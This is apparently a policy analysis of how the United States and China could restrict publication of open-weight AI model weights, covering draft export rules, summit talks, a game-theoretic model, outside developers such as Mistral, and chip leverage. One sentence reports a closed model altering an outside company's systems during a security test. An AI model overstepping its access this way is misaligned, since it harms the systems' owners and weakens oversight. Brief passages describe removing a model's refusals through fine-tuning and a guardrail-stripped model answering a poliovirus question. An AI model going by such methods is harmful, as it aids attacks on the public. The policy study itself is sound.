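The annex to the announcement sets the tests of size and rank. A model needs to meet only one of them, by having taken at least 10^26 operations to train, having at least 2 trillion weights, or ranking among the top ten in the world in ability. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article from the magazine Southern Window, gives both the figures and the rule that one is enough. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, reports the same three numbers from a post by Yuyuan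 Tantian.

The tests overlap, which makes them harder to avoid. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 each have more than 2 trillion weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, so a rule based on weights alone would miss it, but 荣 places it in the global top ten. The operations threshold is the same as in the abandoned American rule.

Size and rank are still indirect measures of danger. A large model trained without hacking material could need a licence while a smaller, more dangerous one did not. A model can also drop out of the top ten as better ones appear, so one ranked fourth this year may be twentieth in two years and no less able to attack a hospital's network. The other two tests would still cover it if it were large enough, but not if its developers had found a cheaper way to train it. The result would also depend on which ranking officials used. Kimi K3 topped one leaderboard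 for web page design, according to Cheung and Wang, in the same month that government testers found it well behind American models at cyberattacks.

The draft includes more direct measures of agents. According to 荣, one of several alternative tests is whether an agent can break a task into 20 or more steps with at least 80 per cent accuracy and succeed at 90 per cent of them. This measures the agent's competence but does not measure how the agent would use it.

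Only the cyber entries name a harmful ability. In *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a question-and-answer text carried by CCTV News (央视新闻), the commerce ministry says that tools for generating malicious code could be used against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems. It warns of harm to national security and to humanity's common security if non-state groups obtained them. The few-states argument relies on nearly the same reason for restricting release.

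The scope of the cyber entries is uncertain. Almost any strong programming model can write malicious code once someone has removed its refusals. If officials applied the ban to every such model, Chinese companies could hardly publish a good programming model again, which would contradict the ministry's stated support for open source. Officials seem more likely to limit the ban to tools built for attacks, which would leave out the general-purpose models that worry other governments most.

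Other parts of the draft are plainly commercial. It restricts advanced chip designs and the technology for linking clusters of 10,000 or more AI chips. 荣 traces the new rules partly to Manus, an agent start-up that developed its technology in China and moved to Singapore in 2025. Meta then agreed to buy it for $2–2.5 billion. China's planning agency blocked the sale in April 2026, and by August Manus had confirmed that it would remain independent. A government responding to the Manus case wants to stop valuable technology from being sold to foreigners, which is a different problem from a company giving its weights to everyone.

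### Publishing weights under the Chinese draft

A Chinese developer can let foreigners use a restricted model through an API, an app or a website without an export licence, because the technology stays where it is. Installing the model on a foreign customer's computers counts as an export. If the developer uses its own cloud servers abroad, where it keeps more control, the ministry offers an automatic licence.

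The catalogue excludes technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. The exclusion applies to Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose weights anyone can download, but not to ERNIE 5.0, which is closed. It also applies to Z.ai's GLM-5.3, whose weights the company had held back for two weeks because of the model's skill at finding security flaws. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) notes the awkward coincidence that anyone could download the model while the ministries were proposing controls on AI cyber tools.

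The rules cover new open releases, but the ministry promises them automatic licences. It describes the procedure as 即报即出, roughly "report it and it can go". *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet Caixin (财新网), also reports that models published in future can receive such a licence. The ministry's explanation makes no exception for vulnerability discovery, so a company could apparently publish a restricted bug-finding system as easily as a large chatbot.

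Chen wanted frontier models to undergo a security assessment before publication, whereas the draft puts such models in the restricted category but waives the examination that would make the category matter. Only the prohibited list firmly bars publication, and most commercial models probably fall outside it. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics makes a similar judgement in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), saying that export control in most cases does not mean an export ban. Analysts in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, also expect companies to keep exporting restricted technologies lawfully.

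One part of Announcement No. 48 is already binding. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before they export any technology on the draft list, including exports they had begun but not finished. Companies decide for themselves whether a technology is on the list. The duty applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. The duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

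The registration form suits an ordinary sale because it requires the recipient, destination, purpose and expected price, while a public upload has no single recipient and usually no price. Still, an open-weight licence lets people abroad use the model, and Chinese officials appear to treat it as covered. On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". Stan notes that neither company immediately replied to Reuters' requests for comment.

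Those words suggest a stronger system than the announcement describes. The ministry presents registration as a way to learn what companies want to export and to guard against risks, and the announcement lists no grounds for refusing a registration. But if companies obtain rights by registering, officials might be able to withhold those rights. Two companies completed registration within a week, which suggests that officials did not examine the models in much depth. Registration changed little for DeepSeek in practice, since people outside China were already using its models, as ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out.

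The consultation ended on 15 November. There was no sign of a final catalogue by early December, so the registration duty was still in force and the licensing rules were still a draft.

### How close each country is to a release restriction

The two systems compare as follows.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers control? | Officials' concern about a particular closed model; no public threshold | Training data, size, global rank, or a listed cyber or agent technology |
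| Is publication of weights covered? | Not by the August framework; export law exempts published material | Yes for new releases, under the draft; models already public are exempt |
| Who decides? | The White House and the Commerce Department | The commerce ministry, with the science ministry; companies first judge whether the rules apply |
| Is refusal likely? | Officials delayed or suspended closed models in June 2026; they have no established procedure for refusing publication of weights | Unlikely for restricted technology, because licences are automatic; certain for prohibited technology |

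Neither system is yet a binding release restriction. Suppose a Chinese company finished an open-weight model with 4 trillion weights that was good at breaking into networks. In December 2026 it would register and upload the file. Under the draft catalogue it would also report the release and receive an automatic licence. To stop the release, officials would have to classify the model as prohibited technology or pressure the company privately, as they may already have begun to do in the July talks.

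An American company with the same model would not have to tell anyone. Officials who heard about it could ask for a delay, and OpenAI's response in June suggests that a large company might agree. If the company refused, Commerce could send a letter before the upload and defend the letter in court afterwards. That might delay the release by a few weeks even if the government eventually lost. But both approaches depend on officials knowing about the model in time and caring enough to act, so another government could hardly rely on them as the American half of an agreement.

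China is closer than the United States to having the legal power to stop a release. Its draft already treats publishing a large new model as an export that needs a licence, so the ministries could restrict releases by ending automatic approval for models that fail a danger test. They have promised to keep adjusting the catalogue as technology changes, though the example they give is removing outdated entries. US officials have shown more willingness to stop a release, but they would need a new statute, or a court's approval of an untested reading of export law, to dependably stop the publication of weights.

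## Would the United States and China keep to a shared limit?

A government that can legally stop a release will do so only if it expects to gain. China and the United States both have reasons to let their developers publish model weights and reasons to fear the results, but the balance differs.

### Reasons to publish and reasons to withhold

Chinese developers are short of computing power. In November 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A company with too few chips has trouble serving its customers, as Moonshot did when it stopped taking new K3 subscriptions. If the company publishes a model's weights, customers and hosting companies can run the model on their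 own computers. Loke and Casper, writing in The Wire China, say Chinese policymakers value open-weight AI partly because it reduces the effect of American chip controls.

Publishing models may help Chinese chipmakers too. They can adapt their hardware to a popular open model without the developer's help, so its users have one less reason to insist on Nvidia chips. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was building its own chips, though he thought China was probably many years behind.

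Open weights also reassure foreign customers. A company that relies on a closed service can suddenly lose access to it, as Anthropic's customers did in June. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* suggests that the American order may have pushed foreign companies and governments to look at Chinese open models, which no later order can switch off. Customers who run these models on their own computers also don't have to send their data to China.

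Free models support China's diplomatic message in developing countries. On 16 November, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about an AI declaration signed by the United States and nine other countries. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, called AI the common wealth of all humanity and objected to closed, exclusive circles, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026). A government that can't afford to train a model clearly benefits from being able to download one. It might see a deal between Washington and Beijing to withhold the best models as the kind of circle Mao Ning described.

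But China also has to consider misuse. President Xi Jinping told a Shanghai conference in July to "encourage open-source" but warned about AI's advance in the same speech, The Wire China reports. Chinese regulators have taken small steps in response to the worry. Loke and Casper note that the Cyberspace Administration urged open-model developers to assess security flaws more thoroughly, and that a government-affiliated think tank tested 15 Chinese open coding models for misuse and other risks.

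The leading American companies mostly sell access to closed models, so they lose little by withholding weights. Their government's main reason to favour publication is competition with China. American start-ups widely use Chinese open models, and officials worry about losing control of the software built around them. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan said open models have "geostrategic value", according to MacCarthy and Schonander. Some American companies also want to publish. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that in August Meta planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. The previous version, a closed model, had altered an outside company's internal systems during a security test.

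American officials' reasons for withholding models are cyberattacks and biological weapons. Bessent said attackers were already using "dangerous" Chinese models. MacCarthy describes a demonstration in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus for a pandemic, and the model answered. The demonstration shows that the original safeguards offered little protection, but not whether the answer would have worked.

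A joint limit would therefore take away the main Chinese strategy and leave the main American one almost untouched. China would also have little access to the models that American developers kept closed. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use Mythos to repair their software, had 150 members in 15 countries by July, none of them Chinese. Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask what China would gain from the limit.

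### A game with two players

Suppose each country has one developer, the two developers' models are equally dangerous, and each government decides whether to let its developer publish. If only one country publishes, it gains *G* in users and influence, and the other suffers a market loss *L*. Each country suffers harm *h* from misuse if either model is published. If both are published, the harm is still *h*, since attackers need only one model, and the market gains cancel out.

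| | China withholds | China publishes |
|---|---|---|
| US withholds | US: 0; China: 0 | US: −*L* − *h*; China: *G* − *h* |
| US publishes | US: *G* − *h*; China: −*L* − *h* | US: −*h*; China: −*h* |

If either the United States or China publishes, the other does better to publish too, because the harm arrives either way and publishing avoids the market loss. Whether the limit holds therefore depends on how each government acts when it expects the other to withhold. Publishing alone brings *G* − *h*, the market gain minus the publisher's own share of the harm, while restraint brings zero. A government therefore does better to publish alone when *G* exceeds *h*.

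Let *h* be 5 and let *G* and *L* both be 3. Publishing alone then brings −2, so each government prefers to withhold as long as the other does. This is a coordination problem, because both withholding and both publishing are stable, and the outcome depends on what each government expects of the other. An agreement that both want can therefore fail just because one suspects the other will publish. With these numbers, a government should publish if it sees more than a 40 per cent chance of the other publishing (the threshold is 1 − *G*/*h* when *G* equals *L*).

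If *G* and *L* rise to 8, a government that publishes alone gets 3, compared with zero if both withhold. Each government then does better by publishing, whether or not the other does, so both end up at −5 instead of zero. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance doesn't solve it, because a government that fully trusts its rival to withhold still has a reason to publish.

A country that publishes a model counts only the harm it suffers itself. If misuse does 40 units of harm worldwide, with 5 falling on each of the two countries and 30 on everyone else, a country that gains 8 from publishing still comes out 3 ahead. A company counts even less of the harm, because it loses only what courts, regulators or customers make it pay.

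A shared limit fails if even one government is tempted to break it. If *G* is 3 for the United States and 8 for China, China publishes whatever the United States does, and the United States follows to limit its losses. Given the two countries' business models, this case is probably closer to reality than the symmetrical ones, although nobody has measured *G* or *h*. The game also leaves out the benefits that both countries get from open models. For most models, these benefits exceed the harm, so there is no reason for a limit.

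Restraint is easier when the game repeats, as it does with each new generation of models. If one breach ends the agreement for good, a government that cheats in the prisoner's dilemma above gains 3 once and then loses 5 in every later round. It gains nothing overall by cheating if it values each round at least three-eighths as much as the one before it (1 − *h*/*G*). That condition is not demanding, but it may fail if leaders believe that the next model will decide the race. President Trump wrote in September that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as quoted in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*.

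### The talks of 2026

The two governments had already held talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander say the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the meeting drifted into trade and politics. Asia Society puts more of the blame on the American side, saying the American channel relied on generalists and did not last past the change of president. Later in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. By mid-2026, that was still the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI.

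Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to try again with a new dialogue. Loke and Casper write that American media reported misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors as one of three AI topics scheduled for the summit, though neither government confirmed it. China announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but the United States had issued no matching statement when Asia Society published its analysis.

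The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September, during trade consultations in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had agreed on an emergency hotline and that the Americans hoped for a common view of the main risks, including runaway AI agents and non-state actors (Hong Kong Economic Journal, *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, 2026).

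Trump had less ambitious plans for the Washington summit that followed. He wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China felt the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But Xi used the visit to urge safeguards, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

The two governments announced a regular dialogue and an incident channel on 26 September and set the next round of talks for November (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Two days later, China's foreign ministry welcomed the talks but said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing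 AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Neither position leaves much room for binding rules agreed by two countries.

The November meeting in Shenzhen looked more promising in advance. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two sides expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Of the topics officials had announced, this was the closest to a release restriction. Six days after the speech, the United States tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. China Daily had already complained in an editorial that Washington was promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports.

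Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions.

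The leaders discussed AI in November, but neither Xinhua nor Bessent reported a separate session of the new dialogue, an exchange of testing methods or any limit on publishing weights. The military understanding broadens the one from 2024, and neither country loses customers by honouring it, whereas China would lose customers from the first day of an agreement to withhold weights. The two presidents expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

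### Proposals for a limit

Loke and Casper propose starting below the level of presidents, with a working group of policy and technical experts that is advised by each country's top developers and meets regularly to compare concerns and practices. If it went well, the group could write shared standards for high-risk open-weight models and later help set red lines for both open and closed models. They think both governments want open models to thrive and would suffer if a disaster turned the public against those models. They also warn that either side might use safety standards to harm the other's companies.

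In an essay published by the Brookings Institution in July, MacCarthy and Schonander would consider release restrictions only once the United States and China trust each other more. They want modest expectations for the next phase of the talks, in which each side would explain how it tests for and reduces a short list of dangers, and would act without waiting for the other to make concessions. They reject McGuire's goal of agreements that would constrain Chinese AI development, and oppose treating the talks like arms control. MacCarthy and Schonander would also leave chip controls off the agenda and rule out trading better chips for limits on Chinese open models. They think China would see pressure over open models as an attempt to hold back its industry.

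This approach could work in the coordination version of the game, because each government already wants to withhold if the other will, and regular contact gives it better grounds for expecting the other to withhold. In the prisoner's dilemma, contact helps only if it changes the payoffs. Shared tests might do so by convincing Chinese officials that a particular model would hurt China more than they had assumed. If *h* rose from 5 to 9 while *G* stayed at 8, China would no longer benefit from publishing alone.

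A shared limit on models with biological capabilities looks more likely to last than one on hacking ability, because a pandemic would spread to the country that published the model and do great harm there. Asia Society suggests that chemical, biological and nuclear risks may be the easiest place to begin technical exchanges, because neither government wants such capabilities to reach others. Hacking is what has worried officials most in 2026, but it is harder to discuss while the United States accuses China of hacking its critical infrastructure. A government may also expect to defend its own networks better than its rival can.

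MacCarthy proposed a tougher approach in August. The United States would ban any model, open or closed, foreign or domestic, that failed to meet its safety requirements. In the game, losing the American market is a penalty subtracted from a Chinese publisher's *G*. With *G* at 8 and *h* at 5, a penalty above 3 would make withholding the better choice.

The usual objection to a ban is that attackers would download the banned model abroad. MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns and child pornography even though some criminals still get them, and that a ban would reach the American platforms and cloud companies that distribute and run large models. That would make casual misuse harder, but MacCarthy concedes that American law can't easily reach offshore facilities and looks to cooperation with China to close the gap. How well the threat works therefore depends on how much Chinese developers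 care about American customers, many of whom pay them nothing because they run the free weights themselves or rent them from a hosting company.

The August plan is also in tension with the July essay that MacCarthy co-wrote. A rule that treats American and Chinese models alike would not require China to give up open models, but Chinese officials might still see a test written in Washington as the kind of pressure the essay warned against. The United States would have a stronger case if it tested its own open models, which the administration's voluntary framework does not cover.

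Each of these plans needs officials who understand the models and have the authority to act on what they learn. Asia Society finds that neither government has a body with both. CAISI has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the American government but can't block a release, while the security agencies have more authority but less expertise. China has no clearly empowered body for judging frontier risks. Asia Society expects one to two years of work to produce a loose set of technical and political channels.

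### Checking on each other

Loke and Casper point out that anyone can inspect open weights. This makes a limit on publishing them easier to check than a limit on training, which might require inspectors in data centres. But attackers can get the weights as soon as anyone can inspect them. Tony Peng, a reporter whom MacCarthy quotes, says published weights spread around the world "in minutes", and a proper safety evaluation takes much longer.

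The visibility of releases still supports restraint in the repeated game, because each government must expect its rival to notice a release at once and retaliate in the next round. But this deterrent is weakest for the most dangerous models, since a single release could do so much harm that punishing the publisher later would help little.

Both sides would also have to agree on what counts as a breach. Trump's June executive order called for a classified benchmark to decide which models have dangerous cyber capabilities, so that adversaries can't learn the threshold. Chinese developers could not check their models against a secret test, and Chinese officials could not tell whether an American complaint was honest. A government could also give weights to favoured companies or allies without a public upload for others to find. If weights appeared anonymously, its rival might not know whether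 they had been released deliberately or stolen.

Advance notice to the other government before a model's weights are published would remove some of these difficulties. British and American testers examined K3 through its online service four days before Moonshot uploaded the weights. An agreement could require a month of such access to give the other government time to test the model and object. The objection might go through the new incident channel, but the public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

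Testers who access a model through a service can't freely alter its weights, so they may miss abilities that fine-tuning would bring out after publication. A foreign government would need the weights to test for those abilities, but few developers would give an unreleased model to a rival state. The foreign government could instead rely on tests by the developer's own government, but that requires some of the trust that open weights were supposed to make unnecessary. Each side could at least show the other how it runs such tests, as Bessent had proposed for Shenzhen.

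## What could developers in other states do?

An agreement between the United States and China would not bind a company in Paris, Toronto or Seoul. If even one such company built a dangerous model and published it, everyone would have access to it, and the agreement would fail to contain models at that level of danger.

### The best model from outside the two countries

The strongest outside developer in late 2026 is Mistral AI, a French start-up. It offered a preview of Mistral Large 4 through an API on 6 October and published the weights on 29 October (Maier 2026, *Le Chonk on the Scales*). Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on many developers' models, gave the preview 38 points on its general index. This was the best result from outside the United States and China, but open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek all scored higher (Downing 2026, *Mistral’s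 new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*).

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures how many days open-weight models take to match closed models' scores. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models, and Amazon's open model Ergo was 177. Mistral is probably more than three months behind in general ability, since it trailed Moonshot in the October tests.

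Mistral is closer in programming and computer security. It trained the model for three more weeks after the preview, then Mistral reported these results for the version it published:

| Test | Mistral Large 4 | Kimi K3 | Best Chinese open model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes a project's maintainer would accept (FrontierCode 2.0) | 19.7% | 17.3% | 19.3% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) |
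| Tasks in a command-line terminal (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 41% | 21% | 40% (GLM-5.3) |
| Finding, reproducing and repairing security flaws (Artificial Analysis Cyber Index) | 51% | 41% | 57% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) |

The best closed models are still well ahead in programming. Anthropic reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent on FrontierCode 2.0. In a blind comparison of programming answers, human graders preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Mistral Large 4 on 78 per cent of prompts.

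The security results are harder to compare with those of closed models. Mistral says the preview ranked among the world's top five on the Cyber Index. It also says Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero on one of the index's tests because they refused the task, so the ranking partly reflects whether a model refuses tasks. Mistral's published version refuses 96.6 per cent of plainly malicious requests, but now that the weights are public, a competent user can remove those refusals with further training.

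Mistral trained the model from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres. It therefore needed American-designed chips, but not an American cloud company or a foreign base model (one whose weights a developer takes as a starting point).

A cluster of 3,800 chips is fairly small. If each chip averaged 10^15 useful operations per second, an assumed round figure, the cluster would take about 30 days to perform 10^25 operations and about 300 days for 10^26. The withdrawn American diffusion rule and the Chinese draft catalogue both set a threshold of 10^26 operations, so Mistral Large 4 may well fall below it. The model has about 1.05 trillion weights, also well under the Chinese draft's limit of 2 trillion. If France copied the Chinese tests, they might not cover France's best model unless officials ranked it among the world's top ten.

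### Canada, South Korea and others

In the October tests, every other model Artificial Analysis had tested from outside the United States and China was weaker than Mistral's, but several countries have developers that train models from scratch and publish them. Cohere, in Canada, released the weights of Command A in March 2025 for non-commercial use, and the South Korean company LG has published several of its EXAONE models.

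Other developers have started from somebody else's weights. In September 2025 a university and a technology company in Abu Dhabi presented K2 Think, built on Alibaba's Qwen. Cheung and Wang note that Singapore's national AI programme also built a recent model on Qwen, and that developers have posted more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face. If China stopped publishing new models, these developers could keep using the old ones, but they would fall further behind unless they learned to train their own.

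Britain's absence from an agreement would matter less than France's. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. The British government has authority over the staff and offices there, but the American government has authority over the parent, so Google would have to follow American rules even if Britain stayed out. Google also keeps its leading models closed.

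### The reward for publishing first

If the United States and China stopped all publication of strong new models tomorrow, the four Chinese developers that outranked Mistral in October would leave the market for new downloadable models, and so would American developers. Mistral would become the leading publisher without improving its model. Anyone who wanted to run an up-to-date model on their own computers would have to use one from Mistral or a weaker competitor.

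The reward for continuing to publish would also grow with compliance, because each developer that stopped would leave more users for the rest. Mistral has already found customers who want open models, which a restriction would make scarce. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) describes the company's pitch to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI. Mistral argues that losing a model in the middle of a cyberattack is a security risk. Few buyers would think this far-fetched after Anthropic's customers lost Fable for 19 days in June.

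Success in France would encourage other governments to fund their own publishers. Companies in the United States and China would then complain that their governments had given the market to foreign competitors without keeping dangerous models from anyone. If either government gave in, the whole agreement could end because of a model built outside both countries.

This argument is strong against a blanket ban on publishing but weaker against a narrow restriction on the most dangerous models, because Chinese and American developers could still publish everything below the danger threshold. Mistral would then face the same competition for most customers as it does today. It would gain an advantage only in models above the threshold, and it would have to train one first.

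### How many outsiders could match a withheld model?

What developers in other states could do depends on where the members set the threshold. If they set it at Kimi K3's level of hacking ability, France would already have to be a member, because Mistral has published a model that scores higher than K3 on the Cyber Index. Such a low threshold would make little sense anyway, now that K3 is public. If they set it at the level of the strongest closed models from Anthropic or OpenAI, no outside developer has yet shown that it could match a withheld model.

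Under the higher threshold, French developers would soon weaken an agreement that left France out. If Mistral stayed six months behind the frontier and published everything, the agreement could keep each new capability out of public hands for about six months. If France joined, the delay would last until a developer in another non-member state caught up. The number of states that need to join therefore depends on how long a delay the members want, as well as on who can train a frontier model today.

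Bringing in France looks feasible. Between the preview and the upload, Mistral gave cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities access to a less restricted version of the model to look for dangers. Those authorities had no announced power to veto the release. But the European Union's 2024 AI Act lets the European Commission ask providers to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine those that refuse. A recall would come too late for published weights, so the Commission would have to act during an interval like the one in October. It would also need to examine the final version. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 28 to 41 per cent between the preview and the upload, so an assessment of the preview could have been out of date.

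### Moving abroad

Developers in the United States or China could also move to a state that permits publication. No state has yet imposed a binding release restriction, so nobody knows how many would move.

The easiest workaround would be to train a model in a foreign data centre. A well-drafted rule can prevent this by covering both models trained in the country and models trained abroad by companies headquartered there. A company could instead send finished weights to a foreign subsidiary and publish them from there. Export rules can apply to that private transfer more easily than to a public upload.

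Moving the whole company is harder. Moving to Singapore did not free the agent start-up Manus from Chinese control, and a large developer would also leave behind data centres, customers and investors. Chinese open-weight developers have more reason to move than the leading American companies, because another country might offer them both freedom to publish their models and easier access to Nvidia chips. American officials could deny them that easier access by still treating a relocated company as Chinese when it applied to buy chips.

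Researchers are the most mobile part of the industry. A government can stop engineers from taking a model's weights but not from using what they know elsewhere, and a democracy would struggle to forbid emigration. A few experienced people from Beijing or San Francisco could probably help Mistral close part of the gap. They would still need chips, money and months of training time, so the restriction would still delay Mistral, but for less time.

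### The American analysis of 2024

In 2024, many American open models were better than most closed models from other countries. That year NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, considered what would happen if one country banned open weights while others allowed them. The country with the ban would have to block foreign websites that hosted the files, and attackers could still download them in other countries.

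NTIA was more interested in the influence that open models could bring. It reasoned that foreign governments and companies might not spend the time and money to build their own models if they could download good American ones. This is also an argument against restricting release, because withholding models gives other countries a reason to train their own. NTIA wanted the United States to be the supplier, but downloads of Chinese open models passed those of American ones in 2025, according to Cheung and Wang. China would therefore now lose more of this influence than the United States would by withholding its models.

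In a comment that NTIA cited in a footnote, the research organisation RAND recommended that anyone planning controls first consider which foreign actors could re-create an equally capable model. NTIA named South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland as economies that actively supported open models. So France was able and inclined to publish models well before Mistral Large 4.

### Chip supply as leverage

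The United States could try to win over France and other outsiders by making chip purchases conditional on good behaviour. Belfield (2024) proposes the most developed version of this idea, the Secure Chips Agreement, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The agreement borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may not export nuclear material to states that lack approved safeguards.

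Each participating state would first regulate its own frontier developers. An international agency would then check that the state met common safety and security standards. States that passed could buy large quantities of the most advanced AI chips, while states that failed would have to fix the problems first. Belfield's domestic rules eventually include a "release gate", where a regulator uses independent tests to decide whether a developer may deploy a risky model. A limit on publishing weights would fit naturally there.

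The plan needs few founding members because a handful of companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the production of advanced chips. For many steps in the supply chain, only one company can do the work. By comparison, each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The plan would also leave most of the electronics trade unaffected, since fewer than one in 400,000 chips is an advanced AI chip.

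Belfield proposes building up enforcement gradually. Chipmakers and large buyers would begin by recording who owns each chip, and reports from just six companies could be enough to start the register. Auditors would later make random visits to check that the chips were at their registered locations. Timing a new chip's reply to a coded message could also help confirm its location, because a chip smuggled to a distant country would take slightly longer to reply. Some chips might need a regularly renewed digital permit to keep working at full speed.

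Belfield argues that developers can't rely on stockpiling chips, because each generation soon becomes outdated. Chip-producing states would have their own reason to take part, since they would not want to supply a "compute haven" that undercut their safety rules and their companies.

### What weakens the leverage

Belfield lists several weaknesses. A buyer can smuggle chips, find ways to train models with fewer of them, or develop a domestic supply. Countries without access could see the scheme as unfairly dividing those allowed a powerful technology from those denied it, a complaint critics also make about the nuclear treaty. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many advanced chips, might be among the first to object. China might see the plan as another hostile measure, although Belfield points out that it would at least offer a way to regain access.

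In 2024, Belfield expected frontier training to cost too much for any start-up. That may still be true at the frontier, but a release restriction has to stop any model above the danger threshold, including one from a developer well behind the leaders. Mistral matched the best Chinese open models in programming with 3,800 chips. If it were refused new chips, Mistral could still use the ones it already owns, which might be enough for another model or two. The threat to withhold chips works better against a developer that wants to stay near the frontier for years than against one that would be content to publish a single dangerous model.

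The United States would also find it awkward to carry out the threat against France, because it would be punishing an ally's company for publishing a model weaker in most respects than Chinese models already online. European governments could respond in kind by restricting sales of the machines that print the most advanced chips, which the Dutch company ASML makes. And a chip cut-off would confirm Mistral's sales pitch that relying on the Americans is dangerous.

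China could weaken the leverage further by selling its own chips to states that the US had refused to supply. Chinese chips are not yet a good substitute. According to Cheung and Wang, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. At that ratio, replacing Mistral's cluster would take about 15,000 Huawei chips, and Chinese factories can't meet demand at home. But the performance and supply of Chinese chips may improve within a few years, and chip leverage would then depend on China's cooperation. Belfield thought an agency of American allies, without China, was more likely. Such an agency would leave out one of the two countries whose consent to a release restriction matters most.

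### The San Francisco Declaration

The United States has started to organise many of the countries that such a plan would need. Its Pax Silica coalition, which aims to protect the supply of chips, minerals and other AI inputs, grew within months from a handful of states to include Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, India, the United Arab Emirates and the EU, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026) reports that in August the State Department had a letter ready telling 35 countries to choose between the American coalition and Beijing's framework.

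On 15 November, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). According to the State Department's account, relayed in The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026), the signatories agreed on a common framework for identifying sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, and promised to protect them together. The sensitive technologies include software and knowledge whose "theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by hostile actors" could create serious military, intelligence or economic risks.

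The declaration is a poor basis for a release restriction. A company that publishes its own weights has stolen nothing, but hostile actors can then acquire them, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether the declaration covers publication. France, the outside state that matters most, has not signed in its own right. Taiwan and the Netherlands, two of the five chip-producing countries on Belfield's list, were also missing from the first ten signatories. The Netherlands was due to sign the following week with Germany and Sweden, according to the South Korean news site inews24, which also reports that the signatories plan to set up working groups.

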